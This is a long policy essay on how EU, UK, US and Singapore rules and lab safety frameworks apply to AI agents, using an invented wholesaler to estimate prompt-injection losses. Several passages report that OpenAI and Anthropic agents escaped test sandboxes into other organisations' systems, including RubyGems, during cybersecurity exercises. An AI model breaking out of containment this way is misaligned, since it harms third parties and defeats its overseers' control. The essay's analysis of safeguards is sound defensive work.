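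Legislators mentioned cost where they wanted it considered. The duty to mark generated text, in Article 50, expressly takes "the costs of implementation" into account, but Article 9 has no such phrase. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, bans systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Providers therefore have a reasonableness test for one of the most serious harms in the Act, while the design duty in Article 9 has only a feasibility test.

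There are also good arguments against the literal reading. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and calls for "an appropriate balance" in applying the measures. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required reduction "as far as possible", but legislators softened it. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* reads the residual-risk duties through proportionality, the general principle of EU law that a burden should not exceed what its purpose requires. A court would probably accept some version of this argument against a safeguard that costs a hundred times what it saves, but the text gives very little guidance on one that costs a third more than it saves. British law at least has a presumption in favour of the safeguard, whereas Article 9 leaves the provider to judge, in the first instance, what residual risk is acceptable.

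No court will rule on this soon, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay was largely due to late technical standards. Most systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption is harder to apply to an agent than to a machine, because an agent's owner may replace its model twice a year and it is unclear whether a new model counts as a significant change.

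### Models with systemic risk

The Act has a separate tier for the most capable general-purpose models. A model is presumed to belong there if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, and it has told firms that autonomy and tool use can be deciding factors.

The extra duties fall on the model's developer. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and report serious incidents. The duty to mitigate has no stated cost limit, but it covers only systemic risks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines these as risks with a significant impact on the EU market or society that can spread at scale, which would exclude a single diverted invoice.

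Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code sets stricter conditions for accepting risk than the text of the Act does. A developer that signs must define risk tiers in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and say which tiers it would accept. It must leave a margin for error and proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold the model back. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when the risks stop being acceptable.

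The cost of a safeguard is not part of that test. But the developer writes its own acceptance criteria, so it has an incentive to make them lenient when a safeguard is expensive. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can challenge the result.

### The first enforcement case

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or recall it. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Digital Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. If the wholesaler bought its mail assistant from such a developer, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise the wholesaler.

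The first test of these powers looks likely to involve OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, both companies' agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in sandboxes they can't break out of.

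Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

Article 2(8) poses a difficulty for the Commission because it excludes research, testing and development on systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Lawyers have argued since October that this exemption covers the tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is a "product legislation", built around the moment a product reaches the market, and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

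The Commission takes a much broader view. It told Soares that the duties on an advanced model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 partly supports this, since it lists development among the sources of risk that a developer must assess. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required after an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package repository. This implies that the Commission thinks at least one of the duties already applies to accidents in testing.

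Article 2(8) also says that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. This definition weakens the case for counting an agent's activity inside another company's live servers as such testing, because neither company set out to run a trial there.

A better argument depends on what else the companies were doing with the models. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act can apply once a developer deploys a system internally, or once people in the EU use its output. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) similarly treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Its exception for purely internal use doesn't cover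 models with systemic risk.

Under the Act's text, the companies have a strong case if the models had never left testing, but the Commission does if the companies had already sold them in Europe or used them for work there. If the exemption applies, the Act may not have required a sandbox in the setting where these break-ins happened.

Even if the Commission wins, it might not get the safeguards it wants. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider facing a recall can answer that it has shut the model down and is using a different one. He suggested that regulators specify which measures they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

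### What the laboratories promise

The three largest American developers each have their own framework, with tiers based on dangerous capabilities. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

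The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, the framework calls for tighter security against theft of the model and, before release, a safety case.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed the most. Its main set of stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, combines protection against model theft with filters that stop people from using the model to build weapons. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, found that the March 2025 version committed Anthropic to pausing development if a model needed ASL-3 and the company couldn't provide it. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped this unilateral promise. It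 separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt alone from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry.

All three companies leave themselves room to do less if competitors do less. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, say publicly what it is doing, and judge that lowering the requirements does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind's adoption of some measures depends partly on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, which has much the same effect.

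These clauses rest on an argument about marginal benefit. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a developer that filters its own prevents few attacks but still spends money and loses customers. This is a reasonable argument about misuse by outsiders, but every developer can make it about every other, and an English court wouldn't accept it from an employer whose competitors were equally careless. It also doesn't apply to a deployed agent's mistakes, because how a competing laboratory guards its models has no effect on the safety of the wholesaler's invoice.

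Collman and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the laboratories, reviewed five company frameworks dating from 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or set out a process for estimating the probability of harm. They also objected that the frameworks treat test results as the upper limit of what a model can do, when tests establish only a lower limit. If a test misses a dangerous capability, the model is placed in too low a tier and goes without the safeguards that the correct tier would have required.

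### California, New York and Singapore

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes these private frameworks partly enforceable. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with heavier duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Those larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little in its framework, and can later weaken those promises by publishing a revised version with its reasons.

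Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. New York will have a dedicated oversight office, and penalties will rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework asks deployers to consider what data and outside systems an agent can reach, whether it can change them or only read them, how much it does on its own, and whether anyone can undo its actions. It then recommends limits on tools and permissions, human approval at important steps, testing, and monitoring.

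### The rules compared

| Rule | What sets the tier | Safeguards demanded | Wording on cost or feasibility | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed use, or safety role in a regulated product | Risk management, testing, logs, human oversight | "in as far as technically feasible"; residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | National authorities, or the AI Office where one company makes model and system |
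| AI Act, transparency | Contact with people, or generated content | Disclosure and marking | "the costs of implementation" (marking only) | As above |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Model capability, presumed from training compute | Evaluation, mitigation, security, incident reports | No cost limit: "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | AI Office |
| Code of Practice | Risk tiers that the developer defines | Enough to make the risk acceptable | Acceptability, with no cost test | AI Office, for signatories |
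| Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | Misuse filters, security against theft | No cost test; stronger measures depend on the industry | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Dangerous capabilities | Safeguards before release, or during development | "sufficiently minimize"; adjustable if rivals lack safeguards | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Dangerous capabilities | Security against theft, safety case | No cost test; partly depends on rivals | Google DeepMind |
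| California | Training compute and revenue | Those in the developer's own framework | No cost test | Attorney general |
| New York (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | No cost test | Attorney general and a new state office |
| Singapore | The agent's access, autonomy and reversibility | Limited permissions, approval, monitoring | No cost test; measures should fit the risk | None (voluntary) |

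California can also hold the three laboratories to their published frameworks, so the companies' own rows are not entirely a matter of trust.

The only binding duty in this table that applies to the mail assistant is to disclose and mark what it writes. None applies to the summariser in its original form. The rows about models apply to whoever built the model, so they don't distinguish between the two agents if the wholesaler runs both on the same model, as it easily could. Only Singapore's framework clearly ranks the mail assistant as riskier than the summariser, and following it would lead the wholesaler to lower the payment limit or require human approval well before it estimated the cost of a quarantine.

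### What tiers miss, and what they are good for

If the wholesaler raised the mail assistant's payment limit from £5,000 to £50,000, the likely loss from one hostile email would grow tenfold, but no binding tier would change. Connecting the agent to a new inbox that anyone can write to would also add risk without changing a binding tier. Stein's counts of downloaded tools suggest that permissions like these are changing quickly, so this is a serious gap.

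The EU can't easily close it by adding to its list. The Commission may add high-risk uses, and the criteria for doing so fit agents quite well, since they include autonomy, a person's ability to override the system, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. But a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and must threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. Paying invoices fails on both counts, so the legislature would have to act. (The Digital Omnibus does mention "Agentic AI", but only as a code for the kinds of system that an outside assessor is qualified to examine.)

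Tiers still have some advantages over weighing each case separately. A firm can look up its duties before it builds anything, and a vendor can design one product for everyone in a tier. Tiers are also easier to enforce. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a recruitment agent keeps logs, whereas disputing the wholesaler's estimate that a quarantine saves £15,000 a year would take experts on both sides.

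The wholesaler also makes that estimate itself. It pays for the safeguard, and could avoid the expense by slightly lowering its estimate of how often fraudsters will succeed. Collman and colleagues make the same complaint about laboratories, which have strong commercial reasons to avoid an honest accounting of risk. Classification has this problem too, since a provider initially decides for itself whether its recruitment tool is exempt. But the provider has to write down its assessment and register the system, and outsiders can check a claim about a tool's purpose much more easily than a claim about a probability.

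Risk tiers can take an agent's permissions into account. A rule could say that an agent which reads strangers' messages may not pay more than £500 without a person's approval, and an inspector could check this on a settings page. Such a rule would have put the mail assistant and the summariser in different tiers from the start. It would also need to cap the daily total, or a fraudster could collect £5,000 in ten payments.

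## Checking whether a safeguard is already accepted good practice

The binding tier rules don't limit what the wholesaler's mail assistant may pay without approval. Under ALARP, though, a safeguard can become the expected minimum once the regulator accepts it as good practice, even if no rule names it. HSE tells its staff that good practice settles the great majority of ALARP decisions. An inspector compares the duty-holder's safeguards with those normal for the situation, and usually nobody has to quantify the risk.

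### Why good practice comes before the sums

HSE defines good practice as "standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged and recognised as satisfying the law", provided the duty-holder applies them properly to a case they fit. Most arguments with inspectors are therefore about whether a standard fits the case and how well the duty-holder has applied it. A duty-holder may use a different method if it can show that the method controls the risk at least as well.

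The firm can skip the weighing because whoever set the standard has already done it. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) requires a recognised standard to take account of the sacrifice, the benefits and what is technically feasible. For the same reason, a firm can't use its own calculation to avoid following the standard. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument in an ALARP decision, or as a way to undermine existing good practice. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates railway safety, has a similar rule. Without such rules, any firm could reopen a settled standard by producing its own low estimate of the risk.

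Suppose these rules applied to the wholesaler's money, and human approval of payments were good practice. The firm couldn't refuse approval just because it costs £10,000 a year in staff time. But it could propose instead that its payment software reject any bank account not already on file, and that someone phone the supplier whenever an account changes. With two changes a week and ten minutes a call, that would take about 17 hours a year, or £500. It would probably prevent diverted payments better than approval by a clerk who has already checked dozens of invoices that day. It wouldn't catch an inflated invoice from a genuine supplier, so the firm would still need human approval for amounts that don't match an order.

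Approved Codes of Practice have the strongest legal status. If prosecutors prove that a firm ignored the relevant part of one, the court will find the firm at fault unless it complied with the law in some other way. HSE can also recognise as good practice its own guidance, other departments' guidance, published standards, trade bodies' advice, and unwritten practice that an industry has clearly settled on. It favours standards that remove a hazard or control it through engineering and rely as little as possible on procedures. By that test, a payment limit enforced by software is better than telling staff to check every invoice.

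### When other firms do more

A vendor might tell the wholesaler that two large banks already quarantine their mail agents. HSE calls it a fallacy to infer that a standard is legally required because a few employers have adopted it. Some organisations do more than good practice because they want to be the best, or because they have promised their staff extra protection. Inspectors shouldn't enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. (HSE notes that "best practice" usually means something above the legal minimum, so a firm shouldn't assume that it has to follow advice with that label.)

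HSE also lets a firm return from its own higher standard to the accepted one. The firm should write down its reasons, because the employer in *Walsh* had great difficulty arguing that a precaution was impracticable after adopting it.

ALARP doesn't require every safeguard that might help, or the newest one on the market. HSE warns its staff against the "belt and braces" habit of demanding one more barrier, and accepts that bringing older plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable. New installations should meet current good practice from the start. An agent's owner can rarely justify omitting a safeguard by comparing the agent to older plant, since shortening the life of a password costs almost nothing compared with refitting a refinery. The argument is stronger against a quarantine, which requires rebuilding the agent.

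The last fallacy HSE describes is the belief that a firm whose risks are ALARP will have no accidents. Some harm will still happen, and for agents that is close to certain, because nobody has a complete cure for prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that such attacks "will remain a residual risk" that no product can fully remove. It also concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

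### What the cyber agencies recommend for agents

Probably no safeguard for AI agents yet counts as good practice in HSE's strict sense. In its statement on AI, HSE describes benchmarks for AI as still developing, and it plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies. For now, the best candidates come from the cyber agencies, because HSE can recognise guidance from other parts of government as good practice.

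The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026 contains more than a hundred recommended practices. An appendix lists what should be in place before an organisation introduces agents at all:

- The organisation builds the system's infrastructure in a sandboxed environment.
- Each role gets the minimum access it needs, for only as long as it needs it.
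- Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, expire when the job is done.

The agencies are slightly less strict about isolating agents in use, which they recommend "where possible". They want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions are high-impact. They advise against letting agents write to their own logs. They also advise checking permissions each time an agent acts. An agent that checks only at startup may keep using an outdated approval.

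Few firms could follow the whole list, which includes several independent monitoring systems that check one another and cryptographic proof that each agent is running unmodified code. A wholesaler that did all this for a summariser would be making the mistake of adding redundant safeguards.

The NCSC's own advice, from August 2026, is shorter and firmer. It followed several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, agents should "always" run in a sandbox. The system should block network connections by default where possible and allow only those the task needs. Each agent should have its own identity, with credentials that last for the shortest workable time. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, with named people responsible for what the agent does. It also advises firms to start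 with experiments during office hours, and to let agents run overnight or at weekends only once the controls have proved effective.

The NCSC advises that an operator should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. Turner explains that this may require cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model, as well as stopping its own process. The wholesaler would need to know who can revoke the mail assistant's access to the bank, even late on a Saturday night.

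*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the sandbox advice differently, as recommending "robust" sandboxes for higher-risk deployments. The two accounts are consistent if every agent needs a sandbox and riskier agents need a stronger one. The NCSC's four-level scales support that reading. The network scale runs from unrestricted access to a level with no outside connection, where the model runs on local machines. The computing scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware.

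The advice is aimed mainly at organisations whose agents work with significant autonomy. That describes the mail assistant much better than the summariser, and under HSE's definition a standard must fit the case. But the summariser needs access only to the document store and its model, so a basic sandbox would cost very little and the firm would struggle to justify leaving it out.

### What OWASP and NIST add

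OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. It ranks the hijacking of an agent's goals, which includes prompt injection, as the top risk and suggests countermeasures for each risk. The list helps a firm find out what could go wrong with a deployment, but a ranking of risks doesn't show how much protection is enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's work for this kind of threat modelling, but warn that its earlier list for language models may not cover attacks unique to agents.

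NIST, the American standards agency, has mostly extended its general security standards to AI. The joint guidance refers readers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its "zero trust" architecture, in which a system checks every request, including those from users and programs already inside the network. The zero-trust document dates from 2020, before anyone was deploying agents like these, but its principle suits them well. In 2025 NIST proposed adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents.

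The closest thing to a formal standard may be the baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems from ETSI, a European standards body, which the joint guidance lists as further reading. The NCSC's steps against prompt injection also follow an ETSI specification, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Published standards are among the sources of good practice that HSE can recognise, so ETSI's document is a better candidate than a blog post. But it covers AI systems in general, and a firm could meet a general baseline without deciding what its agent may pay for.

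### The standing of each safeguard

The table judges how firmly these bodies recommend each safeguard in late 2026.

| Safeguard | Standing | Supporting text |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Recommended for all agents | "Limit privileges of AI agents to the minimum required" (Australian Signals Directorate) |
| Sandbox | Recommended for all, and stronger for higher risk | Agents "should always operate within sandboxed environments" (Turner, on the NCSC's advice) |
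| Network blocked by default | Recommended for all, where possible | Access "denied by default where possible" (Turner) |
| Short-lived credentials | Recommended for all | "ephemeral credentials that expire when the job is complete" (Australian Signals Directorate) |
| Human approval | Recommended for higher-risk actions | No "high impact actions or outputs without prior human approval" (Australian Signals Directorate) |
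| Filters | Recommended for all, but only as a partial measure | Input controls "can partially mitigate many common risks" (Australian Signals Directorate) |
| Logging | Recommended for all | "comprehensive artefact logging mechanisms by default" (Australian Signals Directorate) |
| Immediate shutdown | Recommended for all | "you should always be able to 'pull the plug'" (NCSC, in Turner) |
| Dual-model quarantine | Research design only | No recommendation by name; the nearest is separate "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" roles (Australian Signals Directorate) |

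The mail assistant currently fails this check. A £5,000 payment to a stranger is expensive to get wrong and hard to reverse, and nobody approves it. The wholesaler should fix that before working on the vendor's quarantine. The summariser needs no approval step because it takes no actions.

Some safeguards that firms rely on heavily are not well accepted as good practice on their own. The NCSC advises against relying only on instructions to the agent, or only on the protections a developer has built into its model. So the wholesaler can't answer an inspector or an angry supplier just by pointing to an instruction that tells its mail assistant to ignore suspicious emails.

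### Does any official body recommend the quarantine?

Neither the joint guidance nor the NCSC's August advice, as Turner and Mascellino describe it, recommends dual-model quarantine by name. The three roles in the joint guidance look similar, and a vendor could reasonably cite them. But the agencies ask only for clear boundaries between the roles, delegated powers that expire, and some form of agreement between agents before they act. They don't require that untrusted text be kept from the agent that plans and acts. A firm could therefore follow the advice without having a quarantine. For example, its Reader could summarise each email for the Orchestrator, and a hostile instruction could survive in the summary.

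The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against the firm's policy before the first agent carries them out. This design also uses two models, but the first still reads the hostile email, and the second may be vulnerable to the same attack.

The best official argument for the quarantine is in the NCSC's post on prompt injection. The post advises designers to assume that an attacker can make a model use any tool it has, so the possible damage is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to those tools. It therefore recommends putting more effort into fixed limits that don't depend on a language model's judgement than into keeping malicious text out. A strict quarantine follows that principle, but so does payment software that rejects unknown accounts, at a small fraction of the cost. The Record reports that the post's author also mentioned a proposed solution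 whose inventor admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Official bodies have good reason to hesitate before recommending anything like that to everyone.

So the wholesaler can't treat the quarantine as accepted good practice, and a court or regulator probably wouldn't either. The quarantine may still be proportionate, but the firm has to decide that on the merits.

### When the advice is still interim

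All of this advice could soon be out of date. The NCSC is writing formal guidance with its partners to replace the August version, and expects effective practice to change as evidence builds up. The joint guidance says that gaps in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. HSE (2025) is also reviewing the ALARP guidelines it wrote for inspectors in 2001, which it calls "historical", but it doesn't intend to change the principles of its wider framework for judging risk.

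More fundamentally, the cyber agencies' joint guidance doesn't compare any safeguard's cost with its benefit. Following good practice saves a firm from making that comparison only if someone has already made it, so the guidance doesn't show that a given safeguard is reasonably practicable for a small wholesaler. HSE would normally also want employers, unions, suppliers and specialists to agree on the practice. That takes time, and the firm might replace its 2026 mail assistant twice before they agree on how to secure it.

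Under HSE's approach to new technology, the duty-holder follows existing good practice as far as it goes, then asks whether anything more would reduce the risk. It compares the cost of any further safeguard with the risk from first principles, under the usual test of gross disproportion. The interim status of advice is therefore not a good reason to wait. Much of the advice is ordinary computer security, such as limited permissions and short-lived credentials, which were good ideas long before agents existed.

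The comparison often needs no arithmetic. HSE expects common sense to be enough when a safeguard is cheap and clearly useful, or very expensive and barely reduces the risk. For the summariser, the wholesaler can restrict the network and keep logs without adding further safeguards. The mail assistant should get a sandbox, short-lived credentials, a check on bank accounts, and approval for unusual payments. Common sense isn't enough to decide whether it also needs the quarantine, so the firm would have to estimate how many hostile emails will still get through in a year and what each would cost.

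## Estimating the risk of one deployment

For each way an agent could do harm, the wholesaler needs to multiply three numbers: how often the opportunity arises in a year, how often the existing safeguards fail when it does, and how much a failure costs. Estimating these numbers well is harder than multiplying them, and for AI agents the failure rate is usually the least reliable estimate.

### From permissions to scenarios

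The firm should start by listing what the agent can read, change and send. It should base the list on the agent's permissions and ignore the agent's instructions, because a hostile email may override them. The mail assistant can read orders, customers' details and anything strangers send it. It can also change the payment queue, email anyone and send money to any account. The summariser can read the shared drive, but it only produces text on an employee's screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models treats any agent that can both read private data and act for its user as exposed to prompt injection. By that rule, the mail assistant is exposed and the summariser mostly isn't.

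The next step is to write harm scenarios, each with a cause, an action and someone who is harmed. For example, a reminder from a supplier might lead the assistant to pay a genuine invoice twice. The NCSC's August advice also includes this kind of exercise, called threat modelling, according to *Cyber roundup* (2026) from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body.

The estimate should list attacks and unprompted harm separately, because an attack requires a hostile message, while any task can go wrong without one. Safeguards also affect the two differently. A quarantine doesn't stop an agent from paying an invoice twice, but a lower payment limit helps with both kinds of harm.

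### The formula

For each scenario,

*expected loss per year* = *N* × *p* × *L*

where *N* is the number of exposures a year, *p* is the chance that the existing safeguards fail on each exposure, and *L* is the loss when they do. The firm adds up the lines to get the deployment's total. (Some losses are too large or too poorly understood to price, and they need separate treatment.)

The chance *p* covers everything that has to go wrong. For an attack, it starts with the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. If the payment software would then block half of the payments, *p* is half the attack success rate. Multiplying these rates is safe only when the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but as many as 10% if both miss the same attacks.

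The loss *L* should include all harm to outsiders, even if they could never recover it from the firm. That harm can be hard to estimate. In August 2026, Beacon, which supplies customer database software to more than 1,000 charities and other organisations, suffered a data breach that didn't involve an agent. According to ICAEW, Beacon thought it unlikely that it could ever identify exactly what the intruder had seen, and advised customers to assume that all their data had been compromised. A firm with poor logs would have to make the same assumption after an agent leaked data, so its estimate of *L* should cover everything the agent can read.

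### The two agents' figures

All the figures in this example are invented. The mail assistant handles 200 emails a day, or 50,000 over 250 working days. If each email leads to four tasks, such as reading it, finding the order, replying and filing, the assistant does 200,000 tasks a year. Suppose 100 of the 50,000 emails are hostile.

A successful attack costs £150,000. The £5,000 limit applies to each payment, not to the daily total, so an agent that pays 40 invoices a day could send a fraudster 20 payments totalling £100,000 in half a day. Customers lose the other £50,000 when the attacker also collects their bank details. Nobody currently approves the assistant's payments, so the firm can use the attack success rate for *p*. It doesn't know that rate, so it tries three values.

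The summariser meets one hostile document a year, perhaps a supplier's PDF that misstates a contract, and a successful one costs £5,000.

| Agent and cause | Exposures a year | Chance of failure | Loss each time | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant, attack | 100 hostile messages | 2% | £150,000 | £300,000 |
| Mail assistant, attack | 100 hostile messages | 1% | £150,000 | £150,000 |
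| Mail assistant, attack | 100 hostile messages | 0.5% | £150,000 | £75,000 |
| Mail assistant, unprompted | 200,000 tasks | 1 in 20,000 | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| Summariser, attack | 1 hostile document | 2% | £5,000 | £100 |
| Summariser, unprompted | 10,000 summaries | 1 in 1,000 | £50 | £500 |

The three attack lines for the mail assistant are alternatives, so the firm should include only one of them in the total.

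The mail assistant's expected loss from attacks is 3,000 times the summariser's, even though 2% of attacks succeed against each, because the assistant meets 100 times as many hostile messages and each successful attack costs 30 times as much. For the summariser, ordinary mistakes cost more than attacks do, so a firm that wants to make it safer should probably improve the accuracy of its summaries.

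If the firm counted only its own money, the first line would fall from £300,000 to £200,000. The customers would still lose the rest.

An expected loss is an average over many years, and no single year will match it. At a success rate of 0.5%, about six years in ten will have no successful attack, and in each of the others the firm and its customers will lose £150,000 or more. A good track record is also weak evidence that the success rate is low, because even at 2% the chance of six months without a successful attack is about 36%.

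### Where an attack success rate comes from

Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, are the obvious place to look for a rate. The most relevant test in Anthropic's September card is a benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, built with British and American government institutes and several developers. Its 37 scenarios are based on attacks from public competitions to hijack frontier models. The attacks aim at irreversible harm, including leaked data and unintended payments. Fable 5.1 is the most robust model Anthropic has tested on this benchmark. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Models seem to be getting harder to hijack, at least with the kinds of attack in these tests.

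The wholesaler still needs to adjust a published rate before using it as *p*. The tests in the September card reflect Anthropic's own products, in which a classifier can pass a request to an older model. A firm that builds its own agent may not have this protection. The card also reports results for coding, tool use, computer use and browsing separately, and the tool-use results are the relevant ones for the mail assistant.

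The firm also has to check whether the rate is per attempt or per attacker. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 18% chance of getting through at least once, and one who makes a hundred has an 87% chance. The firm should therefore use a per-attacker rate only with a count of attackers, and a per-attempt rate with a count of messages. Mixing them up can make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten or more.

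The larger problem is that real attackers can see what failed and try something else, while a fixed test only replays attacks already written. Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020) explain in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* that safety engineers can follow the ALARP process properly and still underestimate the risk, because an intelligent and motivated adversary makes the real risk substantially higher. One remedy they mention is to check the estimate against operational data, though they accept that this isn't always feasible. Developers partly address the problem by also testing against adaptive attackers. Another of Anthropic's system cards has separate sections for external red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for successful attacks. Where a card gives results for both fixed and adaptive attacks, the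 adaptive result is the safer one to use.

A benchmark can also overstate the risk. Competition entrants are skilled and trying to beat an AI model, while most of the fraudulent email a wholesaler receives was written to fool a clerk. If the 100 hostile messages are mostly crude, 2% may be much too high. The count of 100 is also uncertain, since a spam folder shows only the messages the filter caught and staff can't see hidden instructions. Doubling *N* raises the expected loss as much as doubling *p*, so the firm shouldn't spend all its effort estimating the success rate.

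### The rule of three

The firm could instead test its own agent. Suppose it sends the mail assistant 300 hostile emails in a safe copy of its system, and none succeeds. Those 300 trials can't show that the success rate is zero, or close enough to zero.

If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a success is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

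(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, gives *np* ≈ 3, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent has no failures in 300 trials, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. An agent that falls for one hostile email in a hundred would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty.

Even if no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the mail assistant's expected loss could still be as high as £150,000 a year. Doubling the test to 600 trials, again with no successful attacks, lowers that limit to £75,000. To get it below £20,000, the price of the quarantine, the firm would need about 2,250 trials without a successful attack. The summariser hardly needs testing for attacks, because even if every hostile document succeeded, the expected loss would be only £5,000 a year.

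The rule applies only when there are no successes. If six of the 300 emails succeeded, the best estimate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. The expected loss would then be between about £110,000 and £650,000. Johnson and colleagues point out that safety engineers care most about the upper part of such a range, where the risk could be unacceptable. The wholesaler would be sensible to do the same, at least until it has better data.

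These estimates assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. The rule of three allows for chance in the sample, but it can't correct for testing the wrong attacks. Three hundred rewordings of one fake invoice are closer to one trial than to 300. A test in which no attack succeeds also provides little evidence about attacks invented later, and the trials have to be run again if the agent's model is replaced.

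### What the 2026 incidents show

The break-ins that led to California's lawsuit and the European Commission's inquiries are the most detailed public evidence on unprompted harm. The agents were trying to finish cybersecurity exercises that their developers or testers had set, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and no outsider had hijacked them.

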